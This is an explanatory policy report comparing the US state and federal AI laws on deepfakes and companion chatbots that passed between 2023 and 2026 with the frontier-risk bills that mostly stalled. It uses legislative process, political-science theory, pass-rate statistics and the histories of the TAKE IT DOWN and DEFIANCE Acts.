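# Why deepfake and child-safety AI laws passed while frontier-risk bills stalled

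## The two groups of bills and the rival explanations

Between 2023 and 2026, US states enacted many harm-specific AI laws, but most of the early frontier bills stalled, meaning they never became law. Harm-specific laws each target one named harm from AI, such as fake sexual images of real people or chatbots that encourage self-harm. Frontier bills aim to prevent catastrophes (mass casualties, major cyberattacks, loss of human control) involving frontier models, the most capable and costly AI models of their time.

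The first group includes laws that California and New York passed in 2025 on companion chatbots, AI systems designed to hold a continuing, human-like relationship with the user. Operators must warn users that the chatbot is not human and must address risks that include self-harm and sexual content involving minors, according to Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. The best-known frontier bill, California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required safety measures before training and before release. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasted the bill, which dealt mainly with how companies develop a model, with state efforts against bad outputs such as misinformation or abuse. The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

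So legislators acted readily on harms to individuals but hesitated over harms that could, if the warnings are right, kill thousands. This contrast needs explaining, but it has exceptions. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws. In Congress, a child-safety package passed the House by 267 votes to 117, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026), but then faced rival Senate bills. Senators objected that the package lacked a duty of care, a general obligation on companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

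Most bills fail, whatever their subject. By Brennen's count, state legislators introduced more than 100 companion-chatbot bills in the first half of 2026 and enacted 14. A handful of states considered frontier bills in the same months, and only the Illinois legislature passed one. With numbers that small, the two success rates may be similar. The two groups plainly differ in how many states acted and which party controlled them. Republicans held the governorship and both chambers in eight of the states that passed chatbot laws, and Democrats held all three in six. All the frontier laws have come from Democratic states.

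### How bills pass and how they die

A bill in Congress can die without anyone voting against it. It goes first to a committee, a panel of members who specialise in a subject. The chair chooses which bills the committee takes up, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. If a majority of the committee approves the bill, it goes to the full chamber and waits again. In the House, it waits for the majority party's leaders to schedule it. Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

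The Senate can take up a bill at once by unanimous consent if no senator objects. If one does, the leaders must find floor time and, usually, the votes of three-fifths of the Senate to end debate. This favours a bill that nobody wants to be seen opposing over one with majority support but a few determined opponents.

Both chambers must then pass identical text, which the president can veto. Congress rarely musters the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto, so members tend to accommodate the president beforehand. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) linked the lack of consensus on AI to President Trump's opposition to regulation. Any bill unfinished when the two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. The process is roughly the same in state legislatures, where the governor holds the veto.

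Federal law can also override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can do this explicitly, or courts can infer it, for instance where nobody could obey both laws at once (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Preemption*, 2019). Preemption gives companies a reason to want a federal law that is weaker than the state laws it would replace, and gives some supporters of regulation a reason to fight one. None of the three main frontier bills before Congress in early December 2026 would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this a remarkable shift.

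The threat of federal preemption has differed between the two groups of bills. Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but it listed child safety among the subjects that the federal government should leave to the states. Since then, a chatbot bill has been less likely than a frontier bill to face a federal challenge, which makes the two groups harder to compare in 2026.

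The laws also differ in whom they regulate. Some punish people who misuse AI, while others impose a developer duty, a legal obligation on the company that builds or runs the system. An intimate deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Laws that make publishing one a crime punish the user. Chatbot laws and frontier bills both impose developer duties.

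Bills that criminalise deepfakes are poor evidence about why frontier bills stalled, because nearly every explanation predicts that deepfake bills will pass. They differ from frontier bills in almost every way. The victims are visible, developers pay nothing, legislators can often extend an older offence, and hardly anyone doubts the harm. Chatbot bills are a better test because they share with frontier bills the feature that companies object to most.

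### Six explanations and what each predicts

Several explanations may be true at once. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) reports that the political scientist James Q. Wilson thought a single explanation of regulatory politics about as helpful as a single explanation of disease. Distinguishing the explanations is still useful because they lead to different predictions about the same bill.

One explanation is that child-safety bills may be easier to pass because their victims can be identified. A child who died after long conversations with a chatbot has a name, a photograph and parents who can testify, while the people a future catastrophe would kill are still unknown. Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for the claimed tendency to help a specific known person more than an anonymous or statistical one. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest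 groups, makes the related point that "future victims of gun violence" cannot organise because they do not yet know who they are. If this explanation is right, child-safety bills should pass even when industry objects, and frontier bills should fail even when their duties are light and the big developers accept them. A frontier law enacted without an identifiable victim counts against it, as does a child-safety bill that fails despite support from bereaved parents.

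Organised industry opposition is the explanation with the longest academic history. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that members of a large group tend to leave lobbying to one another, while a few firms with a lot at stake will do it themselves. Firms can also give parties and candidates money, fundraising help and jobs, according to an essay from the GW Regulatory Studies Center. If this explanation is right, the type of harm hardly affects whether a bill passes. Bills that criminalise deepfakes pass because developers have no reason to fight them. A bill that imposes expensive duties on chatbot developers should fail just as an equivalent frontier bill does, and a frontier bill should pass once the leading developers stop resisting it.

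A law that passes over united industry opposition is evidence against the view that such opposition explains why bills stall. Wilson's examples from outside AI include the car-safety laws that Congress enacted in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised business groups (Gustavsson, 1980, *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*).

A bill's subject may matter less to its passage than how much it requires. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared six state frontier bills and found that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have placed duties on suppliers of computing power. The laws that California and New York later enacted are closer to transparency laws, which require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents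 but don't dictate which models they may release.

If bills passed because they imposed lighter duties, the same pattern should appear within both groups. Chatbot bills that require only warnings should pass, those with costly obligations should stall, and subject should make little difference among equally demanding bills. Illinois fits this explanation poorly because its law requires third-party audits, in which an independent body checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan. Legislators in California and New York had dropped similar requirements from their bills. A deeper problem is that sponsors often lighten a bill to win over opponents, so light duties and weak opposition tend to occur together. Only a demanding bill that industry did not oppose, or a light one that it did, can separate the two explanations.

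Another possible explanation is that some bills fit existing law better than others. Wilson distinguished adopting a new policy from amending an old one. A new policy usually needs a crisis, unusual leadership or a slow change in opinion before people accept that government should be involved. Afterwards, as Gustavsson summarises the argument, people take the new power for granted. Legislatures could easily extend the crime of sharing real intimate images to cover fake ones, but no American legislature had supervised the training of AI models before. If this explanation is right, the first bill of any new kind should struggle, whatever its subject, and copies should pass more easily. According to Brennen, most of the 2026 chatbot laws do build on the two from 2025. But legislators also had two frontier laws to copy, and by July 2026 only Illinois had followed with a full one, while Connecticut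 had adopted just the whistleblower protections, which suggests that fit with existing law isn't the whole explanation.

Public demand is easy to misread because polls usually measure how many people favour a policy, while legislators have more reason to care how many would change their vote over it. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives the example of background checks at gun shows, which Congress defeated several times even though about 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favoured them. The chapter argues that politicians respond to organised groups, with one exception. They may heed an unorganised public if they expect it to become angry enough to vote on the issue.

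If intensity of demand explains the pattern, bills should move soon after shocks and when AI becomes a voting issue, and frontier bills should benefit as much as child-safety bills. This differs from the explanation about victims because people can intensely fear a technology that has not yet hurt anyone they could name. The demand explanation is less likely if legislators shelved frontier bills when voters were most worried, or passed harm-specific laws that voters had barely noticed.

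Finally, legislators' stated reasons may be their real ones. Hardly anyone denies that intimate deepfakes exist. The debate over SB 1047, by contrast, exposed disagreements among AI researchers, companies and policymakers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), and Newsom endorsed the bill's safety aims even as he vetoed it. Critics at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argued that slowing AI over hypothetical risks does real harm, including some deaths, because it delays new medicines. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* went further and claimed that lawmakers had grown more optimistic as they caught up with the evidence, but its examples, a line in a party platform and a congresswoman who used AI to restore her voice, are weak support for that claim.

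On this view, frontier bills should advance as evidence of danger gets stronger, even if industry's position has not changed, and child-safety bills should also stall where people dispute the remedy. There are signs of both. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the White House briefly explored government review of models before release, though CSIS notes that it settled for a voluntary scheme. State legislators split along party lines over age checks in chatbot bills. This explanation is hard to test because a company with money at stake will also call a risk speculative, so professed doubt proves little by itself. The positions of people who have nothing to gain, and who change their minds when the evidence changes, are much better evidence.

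### Wilson's table of costs and benefits

Wilson also sorted policies by who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. Each can be concentrated on a small, identifiable group or diffuse, meaning spread thinly across almost everyone. Each of the four combinations tends to produce its own kind of politics.

| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest group politics | Entrepreneurial politics (chatbot duty, frontier bill) |
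| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics (deepfake crime) |

Subsidies for sugar growers are a standard case of client politics. A few producers gain a great deal, while each shopper pays slightly more and never notices. In interest group politics, two organised sides, such as unions and employers, fight in public and keep renegotiating the result. Majoritarian politics has no organised side. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives the example of defending the Earth against asteroids, which nobody opposes and nobody lobbies for very hard.

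Laws are hard to pass under entrepreneurial politics because the people they would burden are organised and the people they would benefit are not. Someone has to rouse the public, and a scandal or disaster helps. Wilson observed that such proposals usually centre on an "evil", personified if possible in a company, an industry or a victim. He added that their sponsors have little incentive to compromise, since doing so weakens the moral appeal that holds their support together.

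A law creating a deepfake crime fits best in the majoritarian cell, because anyone might become a victim and the offenders have no trade association. If the law also orders websites to take images down, it moves to a different cell, because the costs then fall on a few companies. A law imposing a duty on chatbot operators is entrepreneurial, because it concentrates costs on them for the benefit of children in general. If bereaved parents organise well enough, however, the contest becomes interest group politics.

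The frontier bill's placement is the most disputable of the three. It most obviously fits the entrepreneurial cell, because a few large developers would bear the costs of protecting everybody. It could also count as interest group politics, because well-funded AI-safety groups lobby for such bills. A transparency law may cost developers very little if they already publish safety plans, which would move it towards the majoritarian cell. In work on Swedish tax policy, Gustavsson had noted the general problem that Wilson never settled whether to measure costs from current practice or from a world with no intervention.

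*Assessing the Lay of the Land* objects that politics shapes who bears the costs, and so sorts issues by which sides are organised instead. The objection that matters most here is from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites. He points out that often nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe thinks a frontier bill benefits every living person, while a sceptic sees no benefit and a diffuse cost in delayed medicines. They would put the same bill in different places in the table, and classifying it more carefully would not settle which of them is right.

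Even on the obvious reading, the table explains only part of the difference. It gives a reason for deepfake crimes to pass more easily than chatbot duties or frontier bills, but it puts those two in the same cell. In the same half-year, 14 states enacted chatbot laws and one legislature passed a frontier bill. Something outside the table must explain that gap, such as whether legislators can name a victim or whether they believe in the danger.

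## How many bills were introduced and enacted from 2023 to 2026

Legislators enacted 14 chatbot laws and one frontier law in 2026, from very different numbers of bills. Comparing how readily they passed each kind requires the share of bills that became law, which can be estimated only roughly from the available counts.

### Totals for each year

The longest series is in MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* and MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, both from a firm that tracks state bills for clients. State legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. They enacted 99 laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, which gives these pass rates:

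- 2024: 99 ÷ 634 = 15.6%
- 2025: 144 ÷ 1,208 = 11.9%

The number of bills nearly doubled while the number of laws rose by 45%, so the enactment rate fell. Neither year's rate is unusual, since MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) puts the average for state bills on all subjects at under 15%.

Most of the 144 laws require nothing of AI companies. Sixty-seven address deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or spread the images or by letting victims sue. Another 22 bind only public bodies; one California law, for example, requires police to disclose when AI helped write a report. Another 27 impose no duties. The remaining 28 impose mandates on private developers or deployers (businesses that use AI systems), and they include the frontier laws in California and New York. The share is smaller over a longer period. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) found rules for developers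 or deployers in 33 of 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025, and those 33 came from 12 states.

The most complete total for 2026 comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) puts the NCSL's late-November count at 1,539 bills and 280 laws, a pass rate of 18.2%. That rate is well above MultiState's for 2025, but the two organizations count different things. A supplement to *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) breaks down the NCSL's 2025 list, which includes state budget items, studies and bills on AI in schools. About 70% of the bills on that list put no obligation on industry.

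On a narrower count, the number of new AI laws fell slightly. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 109 by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states with a new AI law fell more, from 39 to 29, and Brennen suspects federal pressure was the reason. His count stops before California's busiest weeks. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September the governor had signed several more bills on chatbots and independent audits, and that others awaited his decision. Introductions clearly rose in 2026, but it is unknown whether the pass rate did.

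### Why the totals for 2025 disagree

Anyone who wants to know how many AI laws the states passed in 2025 can find answers from about 20 to 159.

| Count | Bills | Laws | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen | not given | 159 | AI laws, with 37 data-centre laws counted separately |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | Broad, including self-driving cars and facial recognition |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20 | Bills likely to affect companies, without criminal or election law |

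Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, give yet another figure, roughly 100 laws in 38 states.

Trackers' counts differ mostly because they cover different topics. A law-firm tracker on LexBlog (2026) leaves out deepfakes, sexual material and election interference because it serves companies that build or use AI. By MultiState's figures, excluding deepfakes alone removes nearly half of the year's AI laws. Someone relying on such a tracker would see few of the harm-specific laws that passed most often.

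The date of a count also affects the total, especially for a category as small as frontier laws. MultiState counted 136 laws on 21 November 2025. Between then and the end of the year, New York's governor signed the state's frontier bill, the RAISE Act, which raised the number of frontier laws in the country from one to two.

Trackers also differ in what they count as enacted. Gluck and colleagues include nine bills that had passed both chambers and were awaiting a governor's decision. According to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), California's governor then vetoed at least two of them, one on chatbots and children and one on digital replicas.

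New York legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers. MultiState counts each pair as two introductions but at most one law, so the pass rate for these bills cannot exceed 50%.

### Separate rates for deepfake, chatbot and frontier bills

Deepfake bills have the best documented pass rate, though only for 2024, when states enacted an estimated 27% of them, compared with 15.6% of AI bills in general. Ballotpedia (2024) counted 294 state deepfake bills that year, up from an average of 28 a year between 2019 and 2023. It did not publish a matching full-year total of laws, but according to its *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025), states had enacted 174 deepfake laws since 2019, 82% of them (about 143) in 2024 and the first half of 2025. Subtracting the 64 enacted in 2025 leaves about 79 for 2024. The true pass rate may be a little lower, because Ballotpedia published its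 bill count in June and legislators could have introduced more afterward.

An enactment rate is only meaningful when the bills and the laws come from the same list, or at least from similar ones. Dividing MultiState's 67 laws for 2025 by the 125 bills counted by CAID, a university tracker, would give a meaningless 54%. CAID evidently uses a much narrower definition than Ballotpedia, since it found only one deepfake bill in 2022, in a period when Ballotpedia was finding 28 a year. Bill counts for 2019 to 2024 also differ: *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) counts 319, while Ballotpedia's figures add up to about 434.

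The chatbot figures meet that standard for 2025 but only loosely for 2026. In the 2025 supplement by Gluck and colleagues, chatbot bills make up 3.8% of the total, which is eight or nine bills. The exact number is uncertain because the chart's smallest category, at 0.4%, would be less than one bill out of 210, and some bills probably count under more than one heading. Five chatbot bills passed both chambers and four became law, so close to half were enacted.

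The number of chatbot bills then rose sharply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 bills in 37 states. With Brennen's 14 laws, the pass rate is 11%. Brennen says only that there were "more than 100" bills, which would make the rate 14% at most. California's later laws would raise either figure.

The pass rate for chatbot bills fell from nearly half to about one in eight in the year when chatbot laws spread fastest. Because the cause was popular, legislators in many states filed bills on it, often several in one state, and most of those were bound to fail. This is a good reason to distrust pass rates as a measure of how easily a bill can win political support.

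Six or seven of the 2025 bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked, or 2.9%, were frontier bills. Two of these, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, passed both chambers and became law, a success rate of about 30%. The supplement lists no other frontier bill as having passed even one chamber.

| Kind of bill | Year | Bills | Laws | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI bills | 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% |
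| All AI bills | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| Deepfake | 2024 | 294 | about 79 | about 27% |
| Chatbot | 2025 | 8 or 9 | 4 | 44–50% |
| Chatbot | 2026 | 100–126 | 14 by July | 11–14% |
| Frontier | 2025 | 6 or 7 | 2 | 29–33% |
| Frontier | 2026 | "a handful" | 1 | unclear |

The 2025 enactment rate for frontier bills depends heavily on which bills count as frontier bills. Gluck and colleagues put another 11 to 13 bills in a separate category, "AI safety", for bills that require safety testing, published safety plans or whistleblower protection. Some of these closely resemble frontier bills. Including all of them would lower the rate to 10–12%, about the same as for AI bills in general.

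Even without this problem, there are too few frontier bills to support a comparison. If each of seven bills had the average 11.9% chance of passing, independently of the others, two or more would pass about one time in five, so two laws from seven bills is weak evidence that frontier bills do better than average. None would pass about two times in five, so even a total of zero would have been weak evidence that they do worse.

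In 2026 Illinois was the only one of Brennen's "handful of states" to pass its frontier bill. If those states had between five and eight such bills in total, the passage rate would be between 12.5% and 20%, roughly in line with the rate for chatbot bills. Steptoe's tracker for the same year lists three enacted frontier measures because it also includes the RAISE Act and a later bill amending it. With so few laws, the choice of which measures to count can triple the total.

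Counting states avoids some of this, since a state that passes one of its five chatbot bills still counts as having acted. Deepfake laws are the most widespread by this measure. Ballotpedia's *15 Deepfake Bills Enacted So Far This Year*, from May 2026, found that 47 states had at least one, all but Alaska, Missouri and Ohio. Chatbot bills passed in 14 of the 37 states where legislators introduced them in 2026, or 38%. In 2025, frontier bills passed in two of at most seven states, or at least 29%. The gap between chatbot and frontier bills is much smaller by this measure than in the number of laws.

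Legislators introduced chatbot bills in 37 states but frontier bills in only a handful. An explanation of why frontier bills stalled therefore has to cover the legislators who never introduced one, as well as the bills that were vetoed or died in committee. Some legislators may have held back because the same few companies build frontier models for the whole country, so once California regulates those companies, another state has less to gain by doing it again. By contrast, a California deepfake law does little for a victim in Ohio whose abuser also lives in Ohio.

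Broad bills against algorithmic discrimination were less successful than frontier bills. These bills target unfair treatment by automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Colorado enacted one in 2024. MultiState identified about a dozen bills in 2025 that would have put broad duties on deployers, and none of those modelled on Colorado's became law. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it. In 2026 Colorado's legislators scaled back their law. Because these bills concern harms that already happen, to people who can come forward, their failure counts against explanations that rely on frontier risk being speculative or its victims unknown. It fits better with explanations based on cost and industry opposition.

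### The Brookings study

One study seems to contradict the idea that harm-specific bills pass easily. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) used the Brookings Institution's tracking of 386 bills, current to 20 October 2025, and grouped about 20 categories into three themes. Bills on "responsible governance", which mostly concern how government works, passed most often, at 38.6% (44 of 114). "Transparency and trust" followed at 15.5%, and "protection of the individual" had the lowest rate. In an earlier analysis, the same team had found more bills against intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material than on any other subject, but none had become law.

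Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 64 deepfake laws by 10 July 2025, 42 of them on sexually explicit material.

Part of the answer is that the theme "Protection of the individual" covers much more than sexual exploitation. It also includes bills on how insurers use AI in decisions about health care, where patients and companies want different things. The study assumes that legislators would agree readily about sexual exploitation, and suggests that disputes over fairness may hold back the theme's other bills.

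Counting pending bills lowers every theme's pass rate, especially for the themes with the most pending bills. Most state legislatures work in two-year sessions, so a bill that has not passed by the end of the first year can often still pass in the second. Around 80% of the transparency bills were still active at the cut-off, and the share was even higher for bills on protection of the individual. A low pass rate in October 2025 could mean that legislators had rejected these bills or just that they had not finished with them. Of the 50 governance bills whose fate was settled, 44 (88%) had passed, compared with 38.6% of all governance bills.

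But neither point is enough. The two themes other than governance held 272 bills, and neither had a pass rate above 15.5%, so together they produced at most 42 laws. Ballotpedia had counted 64 deepfake laws three months before the Brookings cut-off. Unless Brookings filed deepfake crimes under government operations, which is unlikely, it must have missed many of them. A short amendment to a criminal code is easy to overlook if it barely mentions AI. Ballotpedia's dedicated tracker is therefore the better source on the success of deepfake bills.

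The study was mainly meant to explain differences between states. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which records whether each of several conditions is present or absent in each case, then looks for combinations that tend to accompany an outcome. The method suits a few dozen cases in which causes may have an effect only in combination. The six conditions were income, success in reducing poverty, an educated workforce, the business environment, the governor's party and how the state usually votes.

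They found four combinations associated with bills not passing. The strongest association was with a weak business environment, and the second strongest was with a less educated workforce. The third was with high income together with a Democratic-leaning electorate. They speculate that powerful technology firms in such states persuade legislators to hold bills back. The weakest association was with a Democratic governor in a Republican-leaning state.

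The third result is only weak support for the view that industry opposition stops bills, because the study did not measure lobbying and the link to technology firms is the authors' guess. California and New York, both rich and Democratic, passed the first two frontier laws. The analysis also compares states across all the bills they considered, without separating them by subject, so it can't explain why bills on one subject pass and bills on another fail.

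### What a count leaves out

Counting laws gives each one the same weight, so in MultiState's total a Utah law confirming that fraud committed with AI is still fraud counts as much as California's frontier law. States had enacted 174 deepfake laws by mid-2025, almost four for each state that had any, because legislators often deal with child abuse images, intimate images of adults and election media in separate bills. They usually address frontier risk in a single bill. Comparing 67 deepfake laws with two frontier laws therefore exaggerates how much more legislators did about deepfakes, though the gap in the number of states with such laws, 47 to three, is still large.

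Bill counts also don't show how much a bill changed between introduction and signature. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act counts as a success for 2025, but its sponsors had removed many of the private-sector mandates that made it controversial. Connecticut's senators cut a similar bill down to little more than transparency rules, and it still failed. A table of pass rates would show one success and one failure, but not that both legislatures backed away from the original proposals.

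Republicans sponsored 25% of the AI bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025 but 41% of those enacted, so a Republican's bill was about twice as likely to pass as a Democrat's. The bills' subjects and state politics could explain some of this gap. Of the Republican bills, 43% dealt with government oversight and strategy, compared with 27% of the Democratic ones, and such bills tend to pass whoever sponsors them. Republicans also control more legislatures. The totals can't separate these effects from that of the sponsor's party, so they can't show whether frontier bills suffer because Democrats sponsor them. That requires following individual bills to see who opposed them and what their sponsors gave up to get them passed.

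## Laws on intimate and election deepfakes

The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The Act makes publishing an intimate deepfake a federal crime and requires online platforms to remove one within 48 hours of a valid request. The DEFIANCE Act, a second federal bill, would let victims sue. The Senate has passed it unanimously twice, but the House has never voted on it.

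### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Francesca Mani was 14 when she became a victim of AI-generated nude images at her New Jersey high school in 2023. The school told her no law applied, so she set out to get one passed, according to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*. Elliston Berry, a Texan of the same age, had a similar experience that autumn. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, first introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was his main partner.

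Cruz said at the signing that Mani, Berry and two other campaigners had made the law possible. The White House's *ICYMI*, a collection of statements from that day, shows broad support for the law. One congressman recalled a roundtable on Capitol Hill with the first lady, Melania Trump, where teenagers described what fake images had done to them. The chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee thanked the mother of Eli Heacock, a teenager who died after online extortion. The chief executive of X, a company the law regulates, attended and praised the first lady.

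This fits the explanation that lawmakers respond to victims they can see. But this bill, like others against deepfakes, also had nearly every other advantage, including a campaign by the president's wife and little resistance from industry.

The Take It Down Act criminalises "knowingly publishing" an intimate image without the subject's consent, whether the image is authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). If the subject is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and the offence does not cover matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

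The removal duty applies to websites and apps that host user content. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to take down the image and any duplicates, and each violation can cost it $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Platforms had a year to prepare before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency responsible for this part of the Act, began enforcing it on 19 May 2026. The FTC opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or have no way to receive them. Its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) also suggests that platforms give each request a reference number so that victims can track it.

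In the week before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X. The day after the deadline, it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The letters said the companies appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. The Act regulates publishing and hosting such images, so offering a tool that makes them is not in itself a violation.

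### Objections to the removal duty

Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, mostly accepted the need to punish abusers but objected to the removal duty, mainly because they feared wrongful takedowns. The TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts matters of public concern from the crime but not from removal requests. Copyright law, which has a similar takedown system, lets the person who posted the material contest a removal and penalises people who knowingly make false claims. The Act does neither, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. A platform has 48 hours to decide, and deleting an image is much safer for it than keeping the image and risking a fine.

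Supporters reply that a request must come from the person in the image or someone acting for them, and must include a signature and a statement that the subject did not consent. They also point out that a slow process is useless to a victim because other people will have copied the image before it ends. That is a good argument for the deadline, but not for denying an appeal to someone whose lawful post has been removed.

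A narrower concern among critics was that private messaging services would weaken their encryption to avoid violating the Act. The Act exempts email but has no clear exemption for these services, and a company can't inspect messages that only the sender and recipient can read. The reply is that the duty begins only when someone reports a particular image, and that the platform need only make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Act doesn't explicitly require companies to scan private messages. But an encrypted service that can't delete a reported image is still at risk if the FTC reads the Act differently.

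The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years for a federal criminal law, also warned of selective enforcement, in which platforms friendly to the administration might feel free to ignore victims while unfriendly ones would face investigations. The concern had some basis, since Trump had removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 and joked in a speech to Congress that month that he would use the law himself because people treated him so badly online. Defenders of the Act can cite the fact that X, then owned by Trump's ally Elon Musk, received the same reminder as its competitors. Because a reminder imposes no penalty, a better test would be how the FTC responds to well-founded complaints against a platform that the president likes.

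These objections barely affected the bill's passage. The groups that raised them had no victims to testify at a hearing, and several of the largest platforms supported the bill.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would let people shown in sexually explicit deepfakes sue anyone who knowingly made or shared the images without their consent. They could also sue people who asked for and received an image, or who kept one intending to share it. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page on a site that tracks politicians' positions, a court could award $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits. They would have ten years to sue and could use a pseudonym, and labeling the image as fake would not be a defense. The bill extends a right that Congress created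 in 2022 for people whose real intimate images were shared without their consent.

The two federal measures are similar enough to make a useful comparison.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | DEFIANCE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead senators | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Durbin (D), Graham (R) |
| Lead House members | Salazar (R), Dingell (D) | Ocasio-Cortez (D), Lee (R) |
| Remedy | Prison; removal within 48 hours | Damages |
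| Who pays | People who publish images; platforms | People who make, share or seek images |
| Senate | Passed unanimously | Passed unanimously in 2024 and 2026 |
| House | 409–2 | No vote |

If industry opposition decided which bills pass, the DEFIANCE Act should have passed more easily than the Take It Down Act, because it puts no duty on platforms or AI developers. OpenAI was the first AI company to endorse it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement of DEFIANCE Act*. Both bills address the same victims, and Mani spoke for both. The DEFIANCE Act also fits existing law at least as well.

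The House has two copies of the bill. Its own version has been in the Judiciary Committee since May 2025. The version that the Senate passed in January 2026 was still at the House desk on 2 December, according to Semblen, and had not been referred to a committee. House leaders could bring that version straight to the floor, so the committee's inaction can't fully explain the delay. If the House doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse for the second time.

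In January, the bill's sponsors said they were making progress with House leaders, Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported. By July, four people working on the bill had told Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny a victory to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who might run for president in 2028. The bill had nearly 60 cosponsors from both parties, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026), which relays Politico's report. Jim Jordan, the Judiciary chairman, called the bill very important but gave no timetable. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported it but was unsure where it stood in committee, according to Wheeler, in *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It*.

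The four sources were anonymous, and people promoting a bill have a reason to blame its failure on their opponents' pettiness. Their account also fits the second failure better than the first. When the bill stalled in the House in 2024, Ocasio-Cortez was already its lead sponsor there, but there was little talk of 2028. The account is still believable because there is no better explanation. Laurel Lee, the bill's Republican co-leader in the House, did not dismiss the idea but said that it should not be a barrier to a vote. The one recorded objection came from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, who said in June 2024 that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. The Senate passed the bill unanimously the following month.

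On 17 November 2026 Paris Hilton, the television personality, returned to the Capitol to ask for a House vote. She said that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. Despite her fame, the House did not vote in the next two weeks. A handful of leaders can stall a bill even when it has sympathetic victims, low compliance costs and no organised opposition. So when a frontier-risk bill stalls in the House, the reason may be unrelated to its subject.

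### The Grok scandal and Minnesota's ban

Around the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public. One estimate, repeated in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), put the number of sexualised images at about 3 million. As the uproar spread, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January in its second vote on the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026).

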